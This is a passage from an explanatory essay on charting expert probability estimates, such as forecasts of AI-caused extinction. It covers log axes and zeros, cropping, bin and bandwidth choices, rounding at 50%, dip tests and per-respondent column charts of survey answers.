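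The simplest remedy is to drop the zeros. Grilo does so, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". That is a reasonable view of probability, but dropping the zeros skews the description of the group because it removes people from one end only. Removing the one zero among the twenty estimates raises their median from 3% to 5%. In the tournament, the same step removes nearly 7% of the superforecasters, the most sceptical group.

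The analyst who redrew the tournament data used a floor instead and plotted each zero at one in a quadrillion. This keeps every respondent on the chart, but puts the zeros at a position that no respondent chose. If the zero among the twenty estimates is plotted at one in a quadrillion, the axis stretches from six decades to fifteen, and the other nineteen answers occupy only the right-hand 40% of it. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 1.8 decades without the zero, 2.0 with a floor of one in a million and 3.4 with a floor of one in a quadrillion. Quartiles are much less sensitive to the choice of floor. As long as fewer than a quarter of the answers are zero, any floor below the nonzero answers leaves the quartiles unchanged, so the analyst included the zeros when calculating the middle half and excluded them from the standard deviation.

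A separate column for zeros is the best choice for most charts. The designer breaks the axis at its left-hand end and stacks the zeros above their own label. The twenty estimates then appear as 1 at zero and, after the break, 1, 1, 4, 2, 2 and 9. Every estimate stays on the chart, and the break shows that the distance to the next column has no meaning. This works well for bars and dots. A smoothed curve cannot cross the break, so it has to describe only the answers above zero, with the share of zeros printed next to it.

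Some plotting software also offers a hybrid axis that is linear near zero and logarithmic further out. It can show every answer, but the designer has to choose where the scale changes, and that choice can move or create a peak, just as a floor can.

### Where the axis stops

The tournament's dot-and-box plots also left out the highest answers, because the research team ended each axis slightly above the 95th percentile of participants' answers. The team explained this in a footnote early in a report of more than 700 pages.

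One careful reader missed the footnote and assumed that the superforecasters' highest answer on AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 10%, the top of the plot. The reported standard deviation of 2.6 then seemed impossibly large, and the reader wondered whether it was a multiple of the mean. A member of the team replied that it was 2.6 percentage points and that the highest answer in the first stage had been 21.9%.

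The missing dots affected the standard deviation that confused the reader. If one of 88 answers is 21.9% and the rest are zero, the standard deviation is already 2.3 points. So one dot outside the frame may account for most of the 2.6 points in the table.

There was a sensible reason for the cut, since a few high answers on a linear axis squeeze all the others towards zero. But cropping hides the answers of the people who are most worried. The same rule would remove the expert at 90% from a chart of the twenty estimates, and that one answer contributes 30% of the mean. If a designer must crop, a note at the edge of the plot ("1 answer above this line, at 90%") would help readers more than a footnote hundreds of pages away.

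A log-probability axis does not need to be cropped at the top, since 100% is only one decade above 10%, but it has no natural starting point at the bottom. This matters most for solid bars, whose length depends on where the axis begins. The tournament's medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight. If the axis starts at 0.1%, the bar for 3% is two and a half times as long as the bar for 0.38%. If it starts at 0.0001%, the bar for 3% is only a quarter longer. Dots avoid this problem because they show values by position alone.

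### The scale in the question

A follow-up to the tournament suggests that the probability scale on the form respondents fill in can matter more than anything a chart designer does afterwards.

The research team had asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The team then went back to people from the same sample with a different form. It listed ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then completed the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. (Some online summaries attach the 30 million to extinction in general.)

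These are drops by factors of about 750,000 and 600,000. Each covers nearly all of the six decades on the log-probability axis for the twenty estimates.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which one affected the answers. Readers debated this under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament report. One thought the format alone explained the difference, since people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with events like elections, where most chances lie between 5% and 95%. Another suspected the examples and proposed a study that would be cheap and informative: give one group the rare events as percentages and another group everyday events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

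It is also uncertain whether experts would react the same way. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. The reply was that a smaller effect could still be enormous, since a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the results. The institute later listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research aims in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

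Experts in the tournament had numbers to anchor on. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who had answered 22%, suspected that others saw a published estimate of 10% as the pessimists' position and did not want to go above it.

Some survey forms make very small probabilities awkward to enter. The Expert Survey's question about long-run outcomes requires the probabilities to add up to 100%, so a respondent who gives the worst outcome a one-in-a-million chance has to enter 0.0001% and make the rest sum to 99.9999%. Most people would surely round. An empty lower half on a log-probability chart may therefore mean that nobody believes the probability is that low, or that the form discouraged people from saying so. Any chart of the answers should include the wording and format of the question.

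### How well people read logarithmic axes

Logarithmic axes confuse even scientists who use them at work. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses. Respondents saw graphs, randomly assigned either linear axes or two logarithmic axes, of how two animal populations changed with distance from a habitat's edge. On the main measure, 93% read the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones. On some items the gap was as wide as 86% to 9%.

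Respondents struggled with steepness and curvature, but 98% to 99% could tell on either scale whether a population was rising or falling, according to an earlier summary of the survey, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017). Menge's *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* (2018) reports that respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to their understanding of them. One referee, who had helped to get an early version of the paper rejected, misread one of its axes, taking distances of 1 to 100 metres for 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ metres.

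Laypeople make a related mistake. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the total number of American COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked in which of two periods the number had risen more. Their regression results imply that about 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. For an invented disease, which nobody could know about from the news, the figures were 92% and 10%.

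Random guessing would have been right half the time, so confusion alone cannot explain a score of 10%. People evidently misread the graph in a consistent way, treating equal distances as equal numbers of deaths. A curve that flattens on a logarithmic scale then looks like a slowdown, even while daily deaths are increasing.

It is less clear whether the scale changes which policies people support. Ryan and Evers (2020), in *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, found that logarithmic graphs made laypeople see COVID-19 as less dangerous and support interventions less, and that education reduced these effects but did not remove them. A Canadian study, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support for Confinement* (2020), found no effect on support. Romano and colleagues report effects on worry and policy preferences, but none is significant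 at the 5% level in their simplest comparisons of the two groups. The effects appear once the regressions control for how well people understood the graph. Because the scale itself had changed that understanding, these effects are weak evidence.

Logarithmic scales can also help, because they turn steady exponential growth into a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that people could extend an epidemic curve into the future more easily on a logarithmic scale, and that the range of the vertical axis no longer affected their predictions.

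All of these experiments used curves showing change over distance or time. A chart of expert estimates has no growth rate to judge. It also normally has only one logarithmic axis, a format that Menge's team left out of its survey. The findings about slopes and forecasts therefore apply poorly to such charts. The high scores for direction suggest that readers will at least put experts in the right order.

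The mistake that Romano and colleagues found probably carries over, because it concerns distance along an axis. On a log-probability axis, 0.01% and 1% are two decades apart, while 10% and 50% are 0.7 of a decade apart. A reader who interprets distance as percentage points will conclude that the first pair of experts disagree more, even though they differ by about one percentage point and the second pair differ by 40. This would seriously mislead a reader who cares about expected deaths.

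On a linear axis 20 centimetres long, 0.0001% and 0.1% are a fifth of a millimetre apart, so even a careful, trained reader can't see the thousandfold difference between them. A logarithmic axis makes the difference visible, but many readers misread it. For a general audience, the safest course is to print both versions side by side, with each expert in the same colour on both.

Good labels prevent some of the errors. Among the ecologists, 84% preferred real values to logarithms as labels on a logarithmic scale. *Logarithmic scales*, from the Calling Bullshit website about misleading uses of data, also recommends real values, because a reader who overlooks the word "log" in a title will completely misread the scale. For probabilities, that means writing "0.01%" or "1 in 10,000" instead of the "−4" that some software prints. Small unlabelled ticks between the decades also help, since the point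 halfway between 1% and 10% is 3.2%, and many readers would probably guess 5% without them.

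## Histograms and density curves

A histogram divides the axis into intervals, called bins, and draws a bar over each to show how many answers fall inside it. A density curve replaces the bars with a smooth line. With either chart, the designer has to decide how much detail to keep, and that decision can make a camp appear or disappear even after the axis is chosen.

### Bins and their edges

With bins that each span a factor of ten, the nineteen estimates above zero give counts of 1, 1, 4, 2, 2 and 9, with one peak for each camp. Widening the bins to a factor of 100, starting at 0.0001%, gives counts of 2, 6 and 11, which rise from left to right, so the low camp no longer has its own peak.

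If the same wide bins start at 0.00001% instead, the counts are 1, 5, 4 and 9, and the second peak is back. The estimates and the bin width are the same as before. The edges have moved by one decade, so that one bin now covers the gap between the camps. (The last bin also runs on to 1,000%, so few people would choose these edges on purpose.)

Bin edges at round numbers cause a further problem because people tend to answer in round numbers. With ten-point bins on a percentage axis, the three experts who answered exactly 10% are on an edge. The first bar has 11 people if they go into the higher bin and 14 if they go into the lower one. By default, R puts them in the lower bin and Python's NumPy library puts them in the higher one, so the same answers can produce different histograms. Edges are safer at values nobody gave. On a log-probability axis, edges halfway between the powers of ten (0.316%,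 3.16% and so on) give counts of 1, 1, 4, 2, 1, 7 and 3. The only answer near an edge is the 30%, just below 31.6%.

Most software chooses the number of bins automatically. Sturges' rule, the default in R, takes the base-two logarithm of the number of answers, adds one and rounds up. Correll, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Looks Good To Me*, advise against using it to check data, because it assumes a single bell-shaped hump and smooths away many other features. For the nineteen estimates, the rule gives six bins, each spanning about a factor of ten, which does no harm. For the 1,321 researchers who answered one of the Expert Survey's extinction questions, it gives only twelve. On a percentage axis, each bar would be a little over eight points wide, and since the median was 5%, the first bar would contain at least half of the researchers.

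### How a density curve works

To draw a density curve, software places a small bump on each estimate and adds up the bumps:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here f(x) is the height of the curve at x, n is the number of estimates, xᵢ is the i-th estimate, and Σ means the sum over all n estimates. The *kernel*, K, is the shape of each bump and has an area of 1. It is usually the normal curve, K(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π). The *bandwidth*, h, sets the width of each bump, and for a normal kernel it is the bump's standard deviation. Dividing by nh gives the whole curve an area of 1.

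The density curve for the nineteen estimates uses a log-probability axis, with x in decades and a bandwidth of half a decade. At 0.01%, the four experts who gave exactly that answer each contribute K(0), or 0.399, to the curve's height. The expert at 0.001% and the two at 0.1% are one decade away, which is two bandwidths, so each adds K(2), or 0.054. The other experts are too far away to matter. The sum is 1.76, and dividing it by nh, which is 9.5, gives a height of 0.185, or 18.5% of the panel per decade.

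The same calculation along the rest of the axis gives a low peak near 0.01%, a high peak near 20% and a deep trough around 0.5%. Other bandwidths give very different pictures:

| Bandwidth | Peaks | Where they are | Area above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 decades | 9 | on or next to round numbers | 2% |
| 0.5 decades | 2 | 0.01% and 20% | 7% |
| 0.92 decades | 2 | 0.02% and 16% | 13% |
| 2 decades | 1 | 2% | 21% |

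With a bandwidth of two decades, the curve is highest at 2%, even though only two experts gave middling answers, 1% and 5%. A reader would conclude that most of the panel thinks the risk is a few percent. The two camps' peaks merge, as those of overlapping groups do, because smoothing gives each camp a standard deviation of at least two decades. Their centres would have to be about four decades apart to show two peaks, and they are only about three and a half apart.

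The bandwidth of 0.92 in the table is R's default for these estimates. R calculates it with Silverman's rule, which multiplies 0.9 by a measure of the spread (here the standard deviation) and divides by the fifth root of n. Like Sturges' rule, it assumes a single normal distribution. At this setting the trough is only 10% lower than the smaller peak, compared with 58% at a bandwidth of half a decade. A common variant of the rule uses 1.06 instead of 0.9 and gives a bandwidth of 1.08, which leaves the curve almost flat around the low camp. A chart drawn with the default bandwidth may therefore show two camps or one, depending on the software.

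Nineteen answers are too few to determine the right bandwidth. It helps to draw the curve at two or three reasonable bandwidths and trust only the features that appear in all of them. If there is room for just one curve, the caption should give its bandwidth.

### Probabilities above 100% and below zero

The curve also covers impossible probabilities, as the last column of the table shows. A normal bump has no end, so one placed on 90% extends well past 100%. At half a decade, 7% of the curve's area lies above 100%, and at two decades more than a fifth does.

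On a percentage axis, the curve instead spills below zero. R's default bandwidth for all twenty estimates is 7.4 percentage points, which puts 27% of the area under the curve below zero. Many designers cut the curve off at 0%. This removes the impossible values, but it also removes about half of every bump that sits at 0%, so the curve is far too low where the sceptics' estimates are.

When a density curve extends below 0% or above 100%, a good correction is to reflect the excess back across the limit and add it to the curve inside. Another is to smooth the estimates on a log-odds axis, which has no endpoints. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so they need to be marked separately.

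### Violin plots

A violin plot is a density curve turned on its side and mirrored, so a group with two camps should produce a shape with a narrow waist. Designers like it because readers can compare many groups or questions in a single row of violins. A bean plot adds a short line for every answer, and a ridgeline plot stacks ordinary density curves so that they partly overlap. All three depend on a bandwidth, and readers are rarely told which one was used.

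Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2019), in *Analyzing the Fine Structure of Distributions*, tested these charts at their default settings. They first used 1,000 random numbers spread evenly between −2 and 2, which should look flat when plotted. The ridgeline plot, bean plot and ordinary histogram all appeared to have several peaks. The ridgeline, bean and violin plots also dropped towards the ends, because smoothing had spread some of the density past the limits.

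The next test mixed two normal groups of 15,500 points each and moved their means apart. Bean and ridgeline plots showed two peaks once the means were 2.4 standard deviations apart, and histograms did at 2.5. Violin plots from one R package did not show two peaks at any distance tested, although those from another package did. The lack of a narrowing between peaks in a violin plot may therefore reflect the software more than the data.

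Thrun and colleagues showed with real data that density plots can extend well into ranges that contain almost no values. They plotted figures from the accounts of 269 German companies, including six items for which no more than 1% of the values were negative. The bean and ridgeline plots drew roughly a third or more of those distributions below zero.

The tests favour the mirrored density plot, which Thrun and colleagues designed, and a skilled user could have improved the other charts by adjusting their settings. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overstate the number of peaks. But their criticism of default settings seems fair, since most people use the defaults. As a useful safeguard, their software plots individual points instead of a density when there are fewer than 50 values, so it would not draw the twenty estimates as a violin.

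### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

With a bandwidth of 0.1 on a log10 scale, the density curve of the nineteen estimates has nine peaks, all at or near round numbers. The peaks reflect people's tendency to choose round numbers.

The best evidence on rounding comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey in which older Americans give the percent chance of dozens of events. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed its answers from 2002 to 2014. One question, about a major economic depression in the United States within ten years, is fairly similar to a question about catastrophe. Of more than 50,000 responses, 23% were exactly 50 and another 15% were 0 or 100. Only about 1% were not multiples of five. A histogram of these answers with one-point bins would show spikes at multiples of five and almost nothing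 between them.

About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. This is somewhat reassuring for surveys of extinction risk, where many answers are small. It also means heaping distorts the middle of a percentage axis more than the ends, so a peak at 50% is more suspect than one at 3%.

Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, often show a "blip" of answers at 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies in which the blip vanished when people chose from a scale with explicit options. When people had to supply a number themselves, some apparently wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people estimated their chances of living or dying in the next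 ten years, and said whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know. Those who answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they did not know. The effect was strongest among people with little education or numeracy, so it is probably weaker among AI researchers.

Even a few such answers could matter, though. Suppose the two experts at 50% in the invented panel meant "I don't know". Leaving them out lowers the mean from 14.8% to 10.9% and the median from 3% to 0.55%. If they are left in, they look like committed pessimists on a chart, and they form a small peak of their own on a percentage axis.

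*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) proposes using each person's answers to many questions to infer how coarsely they round, then treating each answer as an interval. Someone who uses 30 and 60 but never 35 or 62 seems to round to the nearest ten, so an answer of 30 could mean anything from 25 to 35. If someone uses only 0, 50 and 100, an answer of 50 could mean almost anything from 25 to 75.

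A chart could spread each answer evenly over its interval, which would flatten many false peaks without smoothing the careful answers. This method requires several answers from each person, as in the Expert Survey. When a survey asks only one question, the simplest remedy is to ask people who answered 50% whether they meant it as an estimate or as "I don't know." The chart can then show the two kinds of answer in different shades.

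### When a second peak is real

Hartigans' dip test, which the bixplot software uses before it looks for clusters, avoids both bins and bandwidths by working with the cumulative curve. The test has four steps:

1. Sort the answers and draw their cumulative curve, which rises by 1/n at each answer.
2. Consider every possible one-peaked distribution. Its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, so it bends only once.
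3. Find the curve of this kind that stays closest to the data. The largest vertical distance that remains is the *dip*.
4. Compare the dip with those of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. If few of the random dips are as large, a single peak is a poor explanation.

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, chose the uniform distribution for the last step because, in large samples, it is the one-peaked distribution hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks. A little random clumping can make a sample from a flat distribution look as if it has two peaks. The comparison therefore makes the test cautious, and a result that isn't significant doesn't rule out two camps.

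The significance of a dip depends heavily on sample size. In the tests by Thrun and colleagues, 1,000 evenly spread numbers had a dip of 0.0122, and 44% of chance samples would have had a dip at least that large. German municipalities' shares of income tax had almost the same dip, 0.0120, but with 11,194 values the probability of such a dip by chance was practically zero. According to the manual for the R version of the test, CRAN's *Package {diptest}*, the dip always has the same value with three or fewer answers, so no test is possible.

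Dips that arise by chance shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a dip of 0.0122 among 1,000 answers is equivalent to one of about 0.05 among 59, the number of people in the Summit survey. In a survey of that size, a second camp has to produce a dip well above 0.05 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Heaping makes even this comparison unreliable, as it did for the panel of 2,000, because a uniform distribution never gives the same number twice. For the nineteen estimates on a log-probability axis, the seemingly large dip of 0.105 comes entirely from the four experts who answered exactly 0.01%. Their answers make the cumulative curve jump by 4/19, and the best-fitting smooth curve passes through the middle of the jump, missing by 2/19, or 0.105, at each end. Closing the gap between the camps would not reduce the dip unless it also made 0.01%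 the main peak.

Evidence from outside the distribution can make a second peak more convincing. In October 2005, researchers asked two groups about the risk of pandemic influenza. Public health experts mostly put the probability of efficient transmission at around 10%, with a minority higher, while technology experts gave higher figures, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. If a histogram of both groups together had a second peak, their difference in expertise would make it easier to believe that the peak was real.

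### The Summit's secondary cluster

The organisers of the 2026 Summit survey reported a secondary cluster at 50% and above, a range that covers five ten-point bins, while the main peak, at 20–29%, covers one. The upper quartile was 50%, so at least fifteen of the 59 respondents were in those five bins, an average of at least three per bin. The nine people at 70% or more also average three per bin, so these numbers fit a long, flat tail as well as they fit a distinct second group.

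The cluster may have had more than fifteen members. But since the upper quartile was 50%, any extra members must have answered exactly 50%, the number most prone to heaping. If eight people gave that answer, their answers alone would produce a dip of at least 0.068 (as long as the main peak was elsewhere), which is more than chance usually produces in a sample of this size. The dip test could then indicate two peaks because of heaping at 50%.

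Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If nine people were equally likely to land in the 40–49% bin or the 50–59% bin, they would split 6–3 or more unevenly about half the time. With three people in the first bin and six in the second, the second bar would be twice as tall, and many readers would see the start of a new peak.

The case for a separate camp of pessimists at the Summit is therefore weak. The survey does show that high estimates were common in this group, and a count such as "9 of 59 answered 70% or more" conveys that without relying on a peak.

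### Fixed bins at the Harvard event

At the March 2026 event at Harvard, the audience had to choose from seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The survey team therefore set the histogram's bins before anyone answered, and changing the axis or bin width later can't recover where answers fell within each range.

Most of the loss is at the low end, where ten of the twenty invented experts, including the whole low camp, would fall in the "under 5%" range. The median AI researcher answered 5% to the original version of the question, which would be on the boundary between the first two ranges.

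The ranges also differ in width. If bar height shows counts, ten people in the five-point range at the bottom look the same as ten people in the twenty-point range in the middle, even though the bottom range has four times the density. The height of each bar should instead be the share of respondents divided by the width of the range, so that the bar's area shows the share. A designer who wants to show counts can label the bars as seven categories and leave out the percentage axis.

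*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows the answers from the 89 people who completed both surveys as density curves, with one pair of curves for each level of familiarity with the subject. The paper's calculations replace each answer range with its midpoint, so 40–60% counts as 50% and the next range counts as 70%. If the curves use the same midpoints, the bandwidth determines their shape between those points, regardless of what people believed. Equal numbers of answers at 50% and 70% would produce two peaks if the bandwidth is below ten points and one peak if it is above.

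The curves for the self-described experts are based on only ten people. Eight of them chose the same range before and after the event, and two chose a lower one afterward. A small before-and-after table would show all of their answers.

It is unclear whether the format reduced the use of 50% to mean "I don't know". Explicit options removed the excess of 50% answers in experiments by Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, but the Harvard form labelled its middle range "roughly a coin flip", which may have encouraged such answers.

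### What people see in these charts

Correll and colleagues tested whether people notice flaws in a distribution. Each participant saw sets of twenty small charts. In each set, nineteen showed random samples of 50 points from a normal distribution, and one had a flaw: a gap in the middle, a spike of identical values, or a clump of points far out at one end. The flaw affected 10, 15 or 20 of the 50 points. Participants knew which kind of flaw to look for, and guessing would have identified the flawed chart 5% of the time.

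The 30 people in the analysis found the flawed chart in 49% of trials. Density curves did best overall, at 57%, followed by plots of semi-transparent dots at 48% and histograms at 41%. The gap and the clump are the most relevant to a polarized panel:

| Flaw | Density curves | Dots | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the middle | 44% | 47% | 26% |
| Clump at one end | 64% | 42% | 40% |

People found the gap in only 7% of trials with the seven bins that Sturges' rule recommends, barely better than guessing, and in 36% with fourteen bins. A wide bin that includes a gap also includes the crowded areas on either side, so its bar is only a little shorter than it would be without the gap.

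A narrow bandwidth helped people see spikes, but a wide one made distant clumps easier to spot because it merged scattered points into one visible hill. In one case where ten of the 50 values were identical, 85% of people found the right chart among faint dots, compared with 35% among heavily smoothed curves. Dots therefore seem to be the better first check for an analyst worried about heaping.

Real readers have a harder task than the experiment's participants, since they see one chart without being told that something is wrong with it. But the gaps in the experiment were cut from the middle of a single hump, and the gap in a strongly polarized panel may be much wider and easier to see. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many readers would notice two camps, though the comparison between seven and fourteen bins is a good reason to distrust a coarse histogram.

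People also misjudge the width of a distribution. In *Fitting Bell Curves to Data Distributions using Visualization*, Newburger, Correll and Elmqvist (2023) asked participants to fit a normal curve to data by dragging and stretching it, and analysed the results from 117 of them. Participants placed the centre fairly well, but with histograms they usually made the curve too wide, as if it had to cover every bar. Newburger and colleagues call this the "umbrella effect". One participant said they wanted to fit everything under the curve, although the instructions had not asked for that. The average absolute error in the standard deviation was 32% for histograms and 22% for strip plots, which draw a thin line for each value.

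This is the opposite of the mistake people make with standard-error bars. If the result carries over to expert surveys, readers of a histogram will tend to overestimate how much the experts disagree. But most participants had little training in statistics, and all the data came from normal distributions, so the experiment did not test how people would fit a single bell curve to two separate camps. They would most likely draw a very wide curve centred in the gap between the camps.

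## Charts that show every respondent

Bins and bandwidths matter less when each respondent gets a separate mark. Readers can see exact answers and count the people in any range. The designer still has to decide how to order the marks and handle overlap, and the method suits dozens of people better than thousands.

### Dots and columns

A *strip plot* places a dot or short line at each person's estimate along a single axis. Only the position along the axis has a meaning. People who give the same answer land on the same spot and look like one person, and heaping makes this very common. Semi-transparent dots get darker where they overlap, but it is hard to tell four layers from six. (A strip also shows everyone only if the axis reaches everyone, which the cropped axes in the tournament report did not.)

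*Jittering* moves each dot a random distance at right angles to the axis. The caption should note that this distance has no meaning, because readers used to scatter plots may look for a second variable. Jittering along the probability axis would misrepresent the answers. On a logarithmic axis, moving a dot up by a tenth of a decade turns 10% into 12.6%. Jittered dots can also still overlap. If the centres of four dots land at random in a band ten dot-widths deep, at least two will overlap about 76% of the time. Some software avoids this with a "beeswarm" layout, which moves each dot just far enough to clear its neighbours.

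A stacked dot plot piles up the dots of people who gave the same answer, so the height of a stack is a count. Answers that almost coincide, such as 2.5% and 3%, are awkward. The software must either let their stacks collide or round them into one stack, and rounding brings the bins back. Large surveys also outgrow the format. In the invented panel of 2,000, 400 people answered exactly 0.01%, and with dots one millimetre wide their stack would be 40 centimetres high. (Quantile dotplots look similar, but their dots are not people.)

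Sorted columns give every respondent a column of the same width, in order from the lowest estimate to the highest. The height shows the estimate and the horizontal position shows only its rank, so no columns overlap. A flat stretch means that many people agree, and a sudden step means a gap between answers. However, on a percentage scale ten centimetres high, the columns for the low camp among the twenty estimates are at most a tenth of a millimetre tall, while the other eleven range from one millimetre to nine centimetres. The chart looks like a single slope rising from zero, and the gap between the camps takes up no horizontal space.

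### The twenty estimates as dots

Here are the twenty estimates as stacked dots on a log-probability axis, with a separate column for the zero:

```
                              o
                              o                                o
                              o          o                     o  o    o
 o      o          o          o          o          o       o  o  o o  o o
-+- //  +----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+----------+
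 0   0.0001%    0.001%      0.01%      0.1%         1%        10%        100%
```

A reader can recover nearly everything from this drawing. Nine dots are at 0.1% or below, nine are at 10% or above, and the two in between are at 1% and 5%, so the median lies between those two answers. The four dots at 0.01% and the three at 10% show the heaping. The mean is much harder to judge because it depends mostly on the highest answers, which the axis squeezes together.

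A plain strip would show only the bottom row of dots, hiding eight of the twenty experts because the twenty gave only twelve different answers. It would also hide the low camp. From 0.0001% to 1%, the dots in the bottom row are exactly a factor of ten apart, because all of those experts chose powers of ten, and further right the dots crowd together. Most readers would see one cluster of high estimates with a thin, even tail. Only the heights of the stacks reveal the low camp, so a strip on a logarithmic axis needs stacking or jitter even for a panel this small.

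### One column for each AI researcher

AI Impacts has used sorted columns for the Expert Survey's question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asks researchers to assume that such machines will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", such as a surge in human flourishing, and the worst is "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Between them are "on balance good", a roughly neutral outcome and "on balance bad". Each researcher's answer becomes one column, divided into five segments.

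*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) shows the 2022 answers in order of the probability given to the worst outcome, beside a similar chart for 2016. Grace considered the most notable change to be a new "big black bar of doom" at one end. The share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% to 9%, while the median had stayed at 5%. In 2022, 559 researchers answered the question, so 9% is about 50 people. Their answers account for at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% mean, or about a third of it.

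The chart also shows the mean probability of each outcome, which equals the fraction of the chart in that outcome's colour because all the columns are the same size. In 2022, the means were 24% for extremely good, 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14% for extremely bad. Grace adds the last two to conclude that the researchers put 31% of their combined probability on AI making the world markedly worse. She also warns that the "median 5%" is often misread as meaning that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

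The areas are accurate only if the columns are equally wide. According to a note under each chart, the software may have distorted the widths or left columns out. A shortage of pixels is a likely cause. If 559 columns are drawn in an image 800 pixels wide, 318 of them are one pixel wide and 241 are two, so some researchers take up twice as much width as others.

Grace drew the 2022 answers a second time, sorted by overall optimism, and the order makes a big difference. For example, sorting by the worst outcome puts a researcher who gives 90% to extremely good and 10% to extremely bad closer to the pessimistic end than one who gives 95% to on balance bad and 5% to extremely bad. Sorting by overall optimism reverses them. If the weights for good and bad outcomes are equal and opposite, someone who splits their probability equally between the two extremes gets the same overall score as someone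 who puts everything on neutral. The two appear side by side in the middle, although one expects a momentous result and the other expects a neutral one.

Sorting by the worst outcome is better for questions about catastrophe, because readers can see how many respondents put its probability above any given threshold. The other order is better for checking whether researchers who fear extinction are pessimistic in general.

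For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues plotted a random 800 of the 2,704 answers, ordered by a weighted sum of the five probabilities in each. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Since 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, more than half of the people at or above that level were optimists overall. Likewise, 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least 5%. AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. A chart of extinction estimates alone would not show this, and readers could easily assume that everyone with a high estimate was a pessimist.

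Plotting a random sample of only 800 people loses little accuracy for large groups. Of all respondents, 38% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%, and the share in the sample would typically be within one and a half points of that. But the sample can miss very small groups. If three people gave an unusual answer, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them appears.

### Invisible estimates and missing people

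In these columns, a researcher who gives extinction one chance in 10,000 looks the same as one who gives it none. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of the 2023 respondents gave some probability to both extremes, but readers can't get that figure from the columns. A logarithmic scale wouldn't help, because the lengths of the five segments would no longer add up to a whole column. The best remedy is a second chart that shows each person's probability for the worst outcome as a dot on a log-probability axis.

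People who did not answer have no column. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave no answer to this question, and only 73% finished the survey. More importantly, only 17% of the researchers contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023 took part. A blank block for the researchers who did not take part in 2023 would be more than five times as wide as the block of respondents.

The researchers who did not respond may not differ much from those who did. AI Impacts usually offered payment and kept AI risk out of the invitation, to avoid attracting mainly worried people. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. Only 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so activists probably did not dominate the sample. Still, a chart with hundreds of columns looks like a census of the field,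 so its caption should give the response rate.

### How firmly experts hold their views

Identical columns of dots can hide large differences in how firmly experts hold their estimates. CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, describes two hypothetical experts who both give an event a probability of 0.3, although one knows the science well and the other knows little. If an interviewer asks how much new information might change their answers, the first may give a narrow range and the second a wide one. The chapter usually advises against collecting ranges for probabilities, since a probability already expresses uncertainty, but it makes an exception for this purpose. A chart could show each range as a thin line through the expert's dot.

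When experts are estimating a quantity, each can give a whole probability distribution. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published a chart with a separate box plot for each climate expert they had interviewed. *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues, 2009) reproduces two parts of the chart. The width of each box shows one expert's uncertainty, and differences between the boxes show disagreement.

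All but one of the experts largely agreed about climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. They disagreed much more about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, which some expected to grow and others to shrink. An average of their estimates could have been near zero, as if the experts expected no change.

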